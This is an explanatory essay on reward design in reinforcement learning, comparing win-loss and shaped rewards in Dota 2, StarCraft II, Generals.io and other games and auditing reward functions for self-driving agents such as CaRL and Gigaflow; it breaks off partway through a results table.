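OpenAI Five lost both of its games against professionals at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI (2019) attributes the difference mainly to training with eight times as much computation. By then the system had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota against itself, using its latest version as the opponent in 80% of games and older versions in the rest.

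OG may have been weaker that spring than its title suggests. Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher, noted that a ranking based on tournament results placed OG about 11th at the time. He did not think this mattered much, since OpenAI Five had beaten other professional teams and he expected that with further training it would beat the best ones.

OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. At a 2017 event, players had found several tricks that beat the one-on-one bot, such as luring a crowd of creeps around the map, and the developers wanted to know whether the same would happen to the full team. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human players left before the end, some before the game had properly begun. Excluding these games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it.

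These results apply to a restricted form of Dota 2. Both sides chose from 17 heroes instead of the usual 117, and the developers removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules, rather than the trained policy, decided which items and abilities the heroes acquired and controlled the courier that delivers purchases. These rules supplied human knowledge outside the reward, so the agent never had to learn from wins and losses which items to buy.

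The developers trained a new agent from scratch with the final version of the game and code, using about a fifth as much computation, and it won over 98% of its games against the original OpenAI Five. The reward was therefore good enough to produce a very strong team twice, which makes it less likely that the first run succeeded by luck. Berner and colleagues consider the extra reward terms important for successful training. They also ran smaller experiments with only a win-loss reward, but they never trained the full system that way.

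### AlphaStar's win-loss reward and human games

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II, kept a reward based on the game's result and drew its additional guidance from human play. Two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies, and a player who loses every building loses. As in Dota 2, much of the map is hidden, and a game involves thousands of actions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that each step offers about 10²⁶ possible choices.

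AlphaStar received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its developers did not discount the result, because they wanted the reward to reflect the true goal of winning. They expected self-play from this reward alone to have trouble discovering new strategies. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units can switch to aircraft only by making a long sequence of correct decisions about what to build and then using the aircraft with some skill. It will lose more often while it uses them clumsily, so training discourages the attempt before the agent has learned how effective they can be.

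To get around this, the developers trained a network to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22%, then refined it on 16,000 winning games by stronger players. The resulting network ranked above 84% of human players before it had learned from any games of its own.

Reinforcement learning started from the imitator and kept using human play in two ways. Training penalized AlphaStar whenever its action probabilities moved away from the imitator's, so it could not quickly abandon something people often did. AlphaStar also received *pseudo-rewards*, extra rewards for following a strategy taken from a human game.

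AlphaStar received two kinds of pseudo-reward. One compared the order in which it built its first 20 buildings and units with the order in the human game. It used the *edit distance*, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other. If the human built a worker, a barracks and a soldier, and AlphaStar built only a worker and a soldier, the distance is 1, because adding the barracks makes the lists match. The other counted the types of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared in one game but not the other. Each kind was active with a probability of 25%, and AlphaStar learned a separate value function for each. In some training games, AlphaStar had no strategy to follow and could choose its own, as it did when it later played against people.

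Vinyals and colleagues measured what the human data contributed in a smaller experiment with one map and one of the game's three factions. The ratings are on an Elo scale where a program that does nothing scores 0:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for moving away from the imitator | 1,400 |
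| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent did worse than StarCraft's built-in "Very Easy" opponent, which scored 418. The agent was rewarded for the right goal, winning, and self-play gave it wins and losses to learn from, but it learned little in the time available. Training the imitation agent further, only for wins, added just 84 points to its score. The larger gains came from continuing to keep the agent close to human play. A longer run without human data might have done better, and the experiment did not test hand-weighted rewards like OpenAI's.

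During training, AlphaStar's value function also received information about the opponent's hidden units. This helped AlphaStar learn from the same results by making it easier to tell whether a good outcome was due to skill or luck. In another small experiment, the extra information raised the average win rate from 22% to 82%. The policy never received it, so AlphaStar could play without it.

The choice of opponents also mattered. DeepMind trained the main agents in a *league* with other agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Adding both types of opponent raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824 in the small experiment. The full league contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving at least one of these specialists, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. Playing the specialists for a win-loss reward gave the main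 agents practice against strategies they would otherwise seldom have met.

The final AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three factions and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server. It played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents could not prepare for it, and the results do not show how well it would have done against people who played it repeatedly.

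Human games gave AlphaStar some of the guidance that the shaped reward gave OpenAI Five. In both cases, the guidance came long before the result and drew on what people already knew about the game. To reward gold, developers have to judge that it is useful and choose a number for how useful. With imitation, nobody has to choose that number, since players who value gold will show it in what they do. But DeepMind still had to decide how strongly to weight the imitation penalty and pseudo-rewards against winning, and a large enough weight on human play could keep an agent from a better strategy that no human uses.

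OpenAI had also collected human games, with 5.8 million recordings of expert Dota matches by August 2017, and described imitating them as a natural place to start on the five-player game. The final system, however, used human data only to vary the items that heroes bought during training. A project with few recorded games could not have used imitation on AlphaStar's scale, which needs many examples of skilled play, whereas OpenAI's developers could write their reward table from their own experience of the game.

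## Experiments comparing win-loss rewards with shaped rewards

OpenAI Five learned from hand-weighted rewards and AlphaStar from human games, but their success does not show that they needed this guidance. Testing this requires training the same program with and without it. Researchers have made this comparison for shaped rewards in several games, mostly on a small scale. Programs trained only on wins and losses generally learned more slowly. In Dota 2 they still became fairly strong, and in Generals.io, another strategy game, one beat the best human players.

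### Dota 2 with a reward only for winning

OpenAI's one-on-one Dota bot beat leading professionals in August 2017, before outsiders knew how it worked. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, Irpan (2017) listed how its reward was defined as an open question. He could imagine reinforcement learning mastering close control of one hero, which he understood to matter most in one-on-one play. He expected the larger strategy of the full game to be the hard part.

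OpenAI trained the bot with a shaped reward, but it also trained a version whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost. According to OpenAI, this version learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress partly stalled midway through training, whereas the shaped runs usually improved smoothly. On TrueSkill, which estimates skill from game results, the win-loss version reached 70, about the level of semi-professional players, and the best shaped bot reached 90.

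This was a single run on 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics processors (GPUs). OpenAI compared the resulting agent with its best bot, so some of the 20-point gap may be because the best bot was trained longer or tuned better. The run still shows that an agent can learn one-on-one Dota quite well without any reward for gold, kills or health.

The five-on-five game is a harder test because it lasts longer and five heroes share each result. Berner and colleagues switched off the intermediate rewards in a small-scale experiment and were surprised that the agent learned to beat their hand-written bot consistently. They rated agents on a separate TrueSkill scale, where random play scores 0 and a difference of 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins about 80% of games:

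| Five-on-five agent | TrueSkill |
|---|---|
| Random play | 0 |
| Hand-written bot, able to beat beginners but not amateurs | about 100 |
| Agent rewarded only for winning | 155 |
| Version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions | 254 |

The 99-point gap to the champion-beating version is weak evidence about the reward's effect, because that version trained for ten months on far more hardware. The small shaped runs in the same paper are a better comparison. Their baseline passed 175 during early training, which took about a week. Berner and colleagues report that the agent rewarded only for winning needed many more games than the shaped one to reach a given level.

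From watching its games, they concluded that this agent played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights later on. One would expect this if its value function first became reliable for states near the end of the game, as AlphaZero's probably did, and that reliability had not yet spread back to the opening.

### Why the win-only run needed a longer horizon

Berner and colleagues also changed the discount horizon for this experiment, from 180 seconds to an hour. They define the horizon as

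H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the time between actions, 0.133 seconds, and γ is the discount factor. A reward that arrives *t* seconds from now has a weight of γ^(t/T), which is very close to e^(−t/H). The weight of a reward one full horizon away is therefore e⁻¹, or about 37%. For a win 45 minutes away, *t* is 2,700 seconds:

| Horizon | γ | Weight of the win |
|---|---|---|
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | e⁻¹⁵, or about 3 in 10 million |
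| 1 hour | 0.99996 | e^(−0.75), or about 0.47 |

With the shorter horizon, a win would have had almost no weight for an agent at the start of the game, and its weight would have passed 5% only in the last nine minutes. A reward for winning alone cannot work with such a short horizon, but a shaped reward can, because gold and experience arrive within seconds. This is probably the reason for the change, though the paper does not give one.

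The experiment therefore changed the reward and the horizon together, and the longer horizon may account for some of the slower learning. Under a one-hour horizon, an action early in the game gets credit or blame for a result that thousands of later actions also affected. When Berner and colleagues tested longer horizons separately, they started from a trained agent because they expected only highly skilled agents to plan long-term. Keeping the 180-second horizon would have been a worse test, however, because the agent would hardly have been training to win.

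### Two ways to fail at StarCraft II

Neither win-loss rewards nor shaped rewards worked at first in StarCraft II. Two years before AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues trained several agents on the full game against its easiest built-in opponent (*StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). Some agents received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Others received the game's running score, which rises as a player gathers resources and builds units.

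None of the agents learned to win reliably from the win-loss reward. The most successful one played a faction whose buildings can fly, and it avoided defeat by keeping them out of the opponent's reach until time ran out. A draw is worth more than a loss, so this was an improvement under the correct reward. But an agent that rarely wins gets little evidence that it can do better than a draw.

Most agents that trained on the score kept their initial workers gathering minerals and built little else. This raised their score steadily, and trying to build or fight risked interrupting their income. The agents therefore settled on a strategy that could never win, which shows that more frequent rewards do not necessarily guide an untrained agent better. AlphaStar later overcame both problems by imitating human players.

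### Generals.io

Much stronger evidence for the win-loss reward comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game that is simpler than StarCraft II or Dota 2 but shares some of their difficulties. Two players expand across a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and the first to capture the other's base wins. Each player sees only their own cells, the neighbouring cells, and a scoreboard of both sides' total land and army. Both players move at the same time every half second.

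Many decisions bring benefits only much later. Every 50 turns, each ordinary cell that a player owns produces one new soldier, so an early lead in land grows. Capturing a neutral castle takes 40 to 50 soldiers and permanently increases production, but leaves the player exposed until the castle has replaced those soldiers.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a Generals.io agent with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, without discounting, human games or intermediate rewards. Like OpenAI Five, the agent learned through PPO and did not search ahead. It always played against its current self, not a pool of older opponents. Self-play games averaged about 730 turns, nine times as long as an 80-move chess game.

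The agent could not learn the full game from the start. The two bases are at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent rarely stumbles onto the other base and captures it. Games without a capture end after 2,048 turns with a reward of 0 for both sides, so nearly every game would have taught the agent nothing. Straka and colleagues therefore began with the bases only 2 to 6 steps apart, where even random moves often lead to a capture. They then widened the distance in four further stages:

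| Stage | Steps between the bases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2–6 |
| 2 | 4–8 |
| 3 | 6–13 |
| 4 | 11–17 |
| 5 | 17–28 |

The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random. This kind of schedule, from easy tasks to hard ones, is called a *curriculum*. This one resembles backward induction because the agent first learns positions close to the end, then uses that knowledge in positions further away. The designer still has to choose the distances and the 60% threshold, just as they would choose the weights in a shaped reward. But a bad choice mainly wastes training time, because the last stage is the real game and, throughout training, the agent is rewarded only for winning.

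Straka and colleagues trained the agent for seven days on four GPUs, then entered it in the game's public one-on-one rankings for two months. It ranked first in all ten weekly tables that overlapped this period and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. A high rating carries over from one week to the next, so the weekly tables are not independent tests, but the results against individual players also support the agent's first-place ranking.

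The agent had some help apart from the curriculum. Its input included earlier observations, such as the location of the enemy base and the last known size of each enemy army, so it did not have to learn to remember them. Its developers also discarded three quarters of the training data, keeping only the turns after which the agent's prospects differed most from its prediction. In many games the winner is clear long before the end, and the remaining turns teach the agent almost nothing. This filtering made each round of training about twice as fast. In a separate one-day test on one GPU, runs that skipped between a quarter and three quarters of the turns ended 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of runs that used them all.

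### The same agent with a shaped reward

Straka and colleagues also trained eight smaller agents, four with the win-loss reward and four with potential-based shaping added to it. The eight runs had the same network, curriculum and training time, so this is the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of reward in a game of this size. The potential was

Φ(s) = 0.3 × clip(log(a/a′) / log 1.6) + 0.3 × clip(log(l/l′) / log 1.3)

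where *a* and *l* are the player's army and land, a′ and l′ are the opponent's, and clip limits each fraction to the range from −1 to 1. An army 1.6 times the size of the opponent's gives the full 0.3, and so does 1.3 times as much land. Beyond those ratios, a bigger lead adds nothing.

If a player has 130 soldiers to the opponent's 100 and 55 cells to 50, the army term is about 0.17 and the land term about 0.11. The two sides started equal, so the player has received 0.28 in bonuses so far. If the player then wins, the potential drops to 0 and the last reward is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72, for a total of 1. If the player loses, the last reward is −1.28 and the total is −1. The shaped reward therefore has the same best policy as the win-loss reward, and the experiment measures only how fast agents learn.

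| Training time on one GPU | Average lead of the shaped agents | Their share of direct games won |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | about 150 Elo | 75% |
| 48 hours | about 90 Elo | 65% |

The shaped agents were slightly behind for about the first 1,500 of 10,000 training rounds, perhaps because the bases were still so close together that a quick attack mattered more than land. The shaped agents then took a clear lead in all four pairs of runs. By 48 hours, two pairs were level, while the shaped agent was still ahead by 152 and 219 points in the other two. The average lead of 90 points is a rough figure because there were only four pairs and their results differed so much.

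Straka and colleagues expect the lead to shrink further with more training. They trained their full agent on roughly ten times as many turns as these small ones, but they never trained a shaped agent on that scale, and such an agent could conceivably have been stronger still. All eight agents used the curriculum, so the comparison also doesn't show whether shaping could have replaced it.

An earlier result from Straka and Schmid seems to contradict this one. Their Generals.io agent with potential-based shaping won 71.9% of its games against a version without shaping, which had settled on an overly aggressive style that opponents could exploit. One might have concluded that the game needs a shaped reward.

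On the Elo scale, however, a win rate of 71.9% corresponds to a lead of about 163 points, close to the 150 points that shaping gave the new agents after a day. The earlier project had a much slower simulator and less computing power, so it may have measured the advantage at a stage when shaping still helped a lot. This may not be the whole explanation, because the earlier agent also started by imitating expert players and had a different network. The earlier agent reached the top 25 in the public rankings. The new agent beat it in 22 of 23 games and lost the other because of a failed connection.

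### Rummy, Territory Paint Wars and fighting games

Other comparisons are harder to interpret, usually because they omit the run that would settle the question. In Indian Rummy, each player holds 13 cards, draws one and discards one per turn, and can win only by arranging all 13 into valid sets and sequences. Random play hardly ever completes a hand, so the game should be a good candidate for needing a shaped reward.

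Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, trained an agent for the two-player game with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, plus a bonus for reducing the point value of unmatched cards. Without the bonus, the agent's win rates fell by up to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the opponent. But the agent had begun by imitating a strong search-based program, so it could already complete hands before it received its first reward. In another run, Mohan left out the imitation and kept the bonus. These are the win rates against the strongest opponent, which is the program that the agent had imitated:

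| | With the bonus | Without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from imitation | 53.9% | 52.2% |
| Starting from scratch | 52.4% | Not tested |

The table includes no run in which the agent had to discover a complete hand from wins and losses alone. It therefore shows that a good start makes the bonus much less important, but not whether an untrained agent needs shaping. Mohan trained each version only once, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

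The bonus does not quite have the guarantee that Mohan claims for it. It equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s), although the agent discounts its rewards with γ = 0.99, and nothing resets the potential to zero when a player loses. Because the potential is the number of points in unmatched cards divided by −130, a player who loses with 65 points ends up with 0.4 less than one who loses with 13. The agent therefore has some reason to lose with fewer points, which is a different goal from winning as often as possible, though human players often care about it too.

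In *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026), two agents move around a grid of 100 cells and paint the ones they step on. They can also lock a cell so that the opponent cannot repaint it. Whoever owns more cells after 250 steps wins. Singh rewarded the agent with 0.1 for each cell gained, 0.5 for each lock, and +1 or −1 for the result. An agent trained without the reward for the result still won 87.1% of its games against a random opponent, compared with 93.9% in a matching run with the full reward.

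This experiment removes the win-loss reward and keeps the rest, the reverse of the experiments in Dota 2 and Generals.io. The difference of 6.8 points is small compared with the variation between runs, since ten runs with the full reward won between 55.7% and 93.9% of their games. The reward for cells also closely tracks the winning condition. It subtracts for lost cells, so ignoring discounting, it totals 0.1 for each cell the agent owns at the end, and an agent with more than 50 cells always wins. Shaped rewards rarely match the winning condition this well.

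An early version of the same agent had a badly chosen reward term. It received 0.05 on every step for each lock made so far, so five locks at step 50 added another 0.05 × 5 × 200 = 50 over the remaining 200 steps. That version had no reward for winning and won only 26.8% of its games against random play. Singh also found three other faults in it, including an error in how the program determined the winner, so the lock reward was not the only cause of the low win rate.

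Some benchmarks come with a shaped reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) specifies one for FightLadder, a platform for training agents on fighting games. Such a reward may well help, but success with it doesn't show that agents need it, for the same reason that OpenAI Five's success doesn't show that agents need shaped rewards.

### When a win-loss reward is enough

An agent learned Generals.io from wins and losses, even though the game has hidden information, simultaneous moves and long matches. These experiments therefore do not support the general claim that complex games need shaped rewards. Whether a project needs shaping seems to depend on conditions more specific than complexity.

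The most basic factor is how often an untrained agent reaches an ending that distinguishes good play from bad. Even random players finish a game of backgammon, so TD-Gammon could start learning from the result. Random players of Generals.io rarely capture a base, and random Rummy players hardly ever complete a hand. Agents learning these games need help, but it does not have to be a reward. Starting closer to the end worked for Generals.io, and imitation gave the Rummy agent a competent start, and neither method changes the reward in the final game.

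Once results do arrive, their number depends on the length of a game. Suppose that a project can afford a billion steps of training, counting a move by either player in chess, a turn in Generals.io and an action in Dota 2 as one step each:

| Game | Steps per game | Results per billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 80 | 12.5 million |
| Generals.io | 730 | 1.4 million |
| Dota 2, five-on-five | 20,000 | 50,000 |

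The same number of steps yields 250 times as many game results in chess as in Dota 2, and the learner has to divide credit for each Dota 2 result among many more actions. OpenAI Five also lacked AlphaZero's search, so it had more to gain from intermediate rewards.

Computing power can make up for long games if the simulator is fast enough. The Generals.io agent trained on about 40 billion turns, or about 55 million games of 730 turns each, which is more games than AlphaZero played in chess. The earlier Generals.io simulator ran at most 8,800 turns a second on a 64-thread machine and would have taken about 53 days to generate that many turns. The new one runs up to 42.8 million turns a second on a single GPU and can generate them in about 16 minutes, not counting the time the neural network takes to choose moves. A project using the old simulator would have had good reason to use shaping,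 even though the game was the same.

OpenAI reported that Dota 2 takes milliseconds to advance by one frame, whereas chess and Go programs take nanoseconds. In 2018, OpenAI Five played 180 years of Dota a day, or about 2 million games of 45 minutes each, on 128,000 processor cores and 256 GPUs. By comparison, the Generals.io agent played nearly 8 million games a day on four GPUs.

OpenAI therefore had enough hardware to produce a very large number of game results. But if a win-loss reward had slowed the five-on-five agent as much as it slowed the one-on-one bot, the ten-month project would have taken several years. Shaping was a sensible way to avoid that delay. The small experiment that reached 155 makes it plausible that a much longer run on wins alone would have scored much higher, but nobody has tested whether such a run could have beaten the world champions.

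## Driving, a task without a win condition

In Dota 2 and Generals.io, shaped rewards only had to speed up learning, because the rules already defined winning. Driving has no such rule. Reaching the destination ends the trip, but it doesn't determine how much risk the car may take on the way, or how much it may inconvenience its passengers and other people on the road.

Suppose a drive across town has five possible outcomes. The car can drive smoothly and take 20 minutes, save three minutes by braking so hard that it frightens its passenger, save three minutes by running a red light at an empty crossing, take 30 minutes because it gives way to everyone, or crash. Most people would rank the smooth trip first and the crash last, but the designer still has to choose values for the three outcomes in between, a choice that doesn't arise when the only outcomes are a win and a loss.

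Real driving also involves fuel, wear on the vehicle, pollution and the effects on pedestrians and cyclists, according to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021). The paper adds that passengers, manufacturers, regulators and residents have different interests, and that driving culture varies between regions, so one set of weights may not suit everybody. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found no standard definition of safety, progress or comfort that a designer could turn into a reward. Nine of the papers they reviewed left out comfort.

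Even the standard tests for driving programs define good driving differently. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) notes that CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. The scoring in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, ignores red lights but penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress. Braking hard for a red light therefore avoids a penalty in CARLA but loses points in nuPlan.

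### How much risk a reward accepts

Suppose a driving agent earns +1 for each kilometre driven and −100 for each crash. A parked car earns 0. A car that crashes once every 100 km also earns 0 on average, because the 100 points for distance cancel the penalty. A car that crashes once every 200 km earns a net 100 points over that distance, so the agent should drive. The two weights therefore imply a maximum acceptable rate of one crash per 100 km, though the designer may never have considered what rate is acceptable.

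People in the United States drive about 829,000 km for every police-reported crash, according to the government figure that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues quote. Under the reward above, a car that crashes nearly 8,300 times as often would therefore still be acceptable. The penalty would have to be 829,000 to make the agent indifferent at the American rate.

That figure may not be the right one either. It leaves out unreported crashes, and a study of San Francisco put the rate there as high as one crash per 24,800 km. A single penalty also treats all crashes alike. Abouelazm and colleagues note that many published rewards penalise a minor bump as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

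Knox and colleagues use a general version of this calculation that works for rewards with more terms. They compare three outcomes: staying parked, arriving safely, and crashing halfway. If *G* is the total reward for an outcome, the agent is indifferent between parking and driving when the probability *p* of arriving satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Under the reward above, a 10 km trip earns 10 if the car arrives and 5 − 100 = −95 if it crashes after 5 km. If p is the probability of arriving, the expected reward is zero when 10p − 95(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 95/105, or about 90.5%. That is 9.5 safe trips for every crash. The safe trips cover 95 km and the crashed trip covers 5 km, so the rate is again one crash per 100 km.

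### An audit of 19 papers

Knox and colleagues applied this calculation and seven other checks to published driving rewards. They collected every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added some from respected venues that specialise in driving. This gave them 19 papers from 2017 to 2020. They arbitrarily chose 10 of the 19 for closer study and wrote to their authors for missing details.

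They treat a failure on any of the first four checks as a fault in the reward, and a failure on the others as a warning:

| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include shaping without a guarantee that it is safe? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did. None of the 8 that they studied closely discussed a guarantee |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash halfway above staying parked |
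| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver would cause |
| Can an agent exploit a loophole? | One known case, and no catastrophic ones |
| Does it leave out something important? | No count |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Does the paper describe the task incompletely? | 9 of 10 |

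Nine of the ten rewards gave enough information for the second and third checks. Seven of them score a crash halfway through the trip above staying parked, because the rewards collected before the crash outweigh the penalty. Even the strictest of the nine permits about 2,000 times as many crashes as the audit's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply, but leaving it out hardly changes the result.

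The known loophole came from the same racing paper. Its reward encouraged the car to stay near the centre of the track, which kept it from taking the fastest line through a bend. Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error had removed more obvious loopholes before publication. They warn that such tuning can fit a reward to one learning algorithm and one amount of training, and that nobody knows how the reward will work with other algorithms or amounts of training.

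Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so under a heavy penalty it can learn to stay parked before it learns to steer. Knox and colleagues suggest defining the task with the proper penalty but starting training with a lower one, as a temporary form of shaping, and raising it as the agent improves.

A reward can fail the risk check and still produce a careful driver. If a car can reach its destination without crashing, a crash gains it nothing, so even a small penalty may be enough. The size of the penalty matters when driving safely means giving up some reward. Suppose a car with a fixed amount of driving time can wait 10 seconds for a gap in traffic or pull out immediately. At 36 km/h, waiting means driving 0.1 km less and losing 0.1 points. With a penalty of 100, the car should pull out if the risk of a crash is below 1 in 1,000. With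 a penalty of 829,000, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 8 million. A low penalty could also lead a car to set out in a snowstorm when a sensible person would stay at home.

### CaRL and the reward for completing a route

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) built CaRL to test whether a much simpler reward could work. They compared that reward with the one used by Roach, a popular program for CARLA. Roach rewards the car at every step for matching the speed, position and direction that hand-written rules define as best.

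Roach's reward has a loophole at traffic lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a car that waits there earns the full reward for speed without risking a collision. Lights in CARLA are red for a long time and green only briefly. Early in training, Roach sometimes learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. In many training runs this behavior later disappeared, but the finished policy still slowed down as it approached green lights, presumably to increase its chance of arriving at a red one.

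CaRL's reward at each step is

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

where RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. Each factor *p* is 1 if the car obeys a particular rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 if it breaks it. If a car covers 0.2% of its route in one step while breaking a rule with a factor of 0.5 (an invented value), it earns 0.1 instead of 0.2. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts T = 1. T is 0 for other infractions. The car can earn at most 100 points on a route, so it gains nothing by waiting or driving in circles.

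Jaeger and colleagues trained both versions with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, and varied the *mini-batch size*, which is the number of samples that each update of the network averages over. The results are CARLA driving scores, which multiply the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction:

| Reward | 256 samples per update | 1,024 samples per update |
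|---|---|---|
| Roach, shaped | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, route completion | 21 | 38 |

With small mini-batches, the shaped reward worked better, as expected for an agent that needs frequent guidance. With large mini-batches, the agent trained on Roach's reward got stuck on many routes, collecting rewards for its position and direction while standing still. Averaged over five training runs each, CaRL's best result is only 4 points above Roach's, and Roach's runs had a standard deviation of 7, so this experiment does not show that the simple reward produces much better driving at the same scale.

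Larger mini-batches let many simulators collect data in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues used this to train CaRL on 300 million samples instead of 10 million, and its score rose to 64. They give Roach's score as 22 with its original training settings, but better settings had already raised it to 34. CaRL also had a wider view of the road and 30 times as much training, so the reward accounts for only part of the 42-point gap. They do not report training with Roach's reward on 300 million samples.

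A hand-written program, PDM-Lite, scored 73 in CARLA, still better than CaRL, although it received information about upcoming hazards that a real car would not have. In nuPlan, CaRL scored 90.6 in traffic that reacts to the car. The best earlier program that relied on learning alone scored 82.7, and the best hand-written one scored 92.1.

CaRL's designers removed many weights, but they still had to decide which infractions end the drive, how much each of the others reduces the reward, and what counts as uncomfortable. They set wide comfort limits so that the car could meet them, and acknowledge that the ride might not be comfortable in a real car. For nuPlan, they added a bonus for every moment without a major infraction, because simulations there continue after the car completes its route.

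CaRL's reward also fails the second check in the audit. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car earns 0. Ignoring discounting, driving earns more than staying parked if the car completes more than 1% of its route before crashing, or 10 to 20 metres on the 1 to 2 km test routes. CARLA's driving score has the same flaw, since a car that crashes halfway scores more than a parked car, which scores zero. Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward to agree with that score, so it makes a similar trade-off between progress and collisions.

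Measuring progress by distance causes another difficulty, which Knox and colleagues illustrate with two taxi services. One always drops its passengers off halfway, while the other cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both complete 50% of the distance on average, but most people would prefer the service that cancels, because they could make other plans.

### Gigaflow and 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play

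Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple kept the usual terms of a driving reward but avoided committing to one set of weights. Their system, Gigaflow, trains a single network that controls up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians on the same map. The reward for each one includes:

- reaching its goal
- avoiding collisions
- staying centred in its lane and aligned with it
- obeying red lights and stop signs
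- keeping acceleration and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, within limits.

The developers drew the weights at random for each agent and gave them to the network as an input. Some agents therefore drove cautiously, others often ran red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. No agent received the others' weights, so each had to cope with drivers whose priorities were unknown to it. After training, the developers could choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining the network.

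A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, the equivalent of 9,500 years of driving, and took less than 10 days on a machine with eight GPUs. The network trained without any examples of human driving, yet it beat the best earlier programs in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, although many of those programs had trained specifically for one benchmark. In Waymax, a simulator based on recordings from Waymo's cars, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The developers judged that it could have avoided only five. In most of the others, another vehicle swerved into it or the scenario began with a collision.

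Gigaflow's agents also drove over 3 million km between incidents in a long simulation, more than three times the distance between police-recorded crashes in the United States. For that test, the developers set every agent to prioritise safety and reduced the random disturbances to the cars' movements. The result therefore measures how well cautious copies of one driver avoid incidents with one another, and doesn't show that Gigaflow is safer than people. All the experiments took place in simulation, and the network received the positions of other road users directly instead of recognising them in camera images.

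Jaeger and colleagues also object that in Waymax, the program's route comes from the human driver's recorded path, which can reveal the lane the human chose. They add that learning to drive under every combination of weights may be wasteful, since Gigaflow needed a trillion samples to score 93.8 in nuPlan, while a version of CaRL scored 93.1 with a billion. The two used similar total computing power because Gigaflow's simulator is much faster.

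Randomising the weights only postpones the choice. The developers still had to set the range for each weight during training, and somebody has to pick the values a real car will use.

### Traffic rules that self-play did not teach

At the University of Tartu in Estonia, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a detailed map of their city, where they hope to use the result in a real car. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* gives the size of every reward term. A car earns 0.25 for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. A collision costs

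C × (1 + 0.1v)

where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *C* is a random number between 0 and 1 for each agent. For the most cautious agents, with C = 1, a collision at 36 km/h costs 2 points, as much as eight waypoints earn. If one counts only these two terms, driving beats staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 40 seconds. Some agents drove far better than this, partly because a collision also ended the drive for any agent with C of at least 0.5 and cost it all its later rewards.

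Sisask and colleagues trained two networks. The table compares the better of the two on each test with Gigaflow:

| Test | Gigaflow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 routes | 93 | 30 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 27 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 23 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 96.4 |

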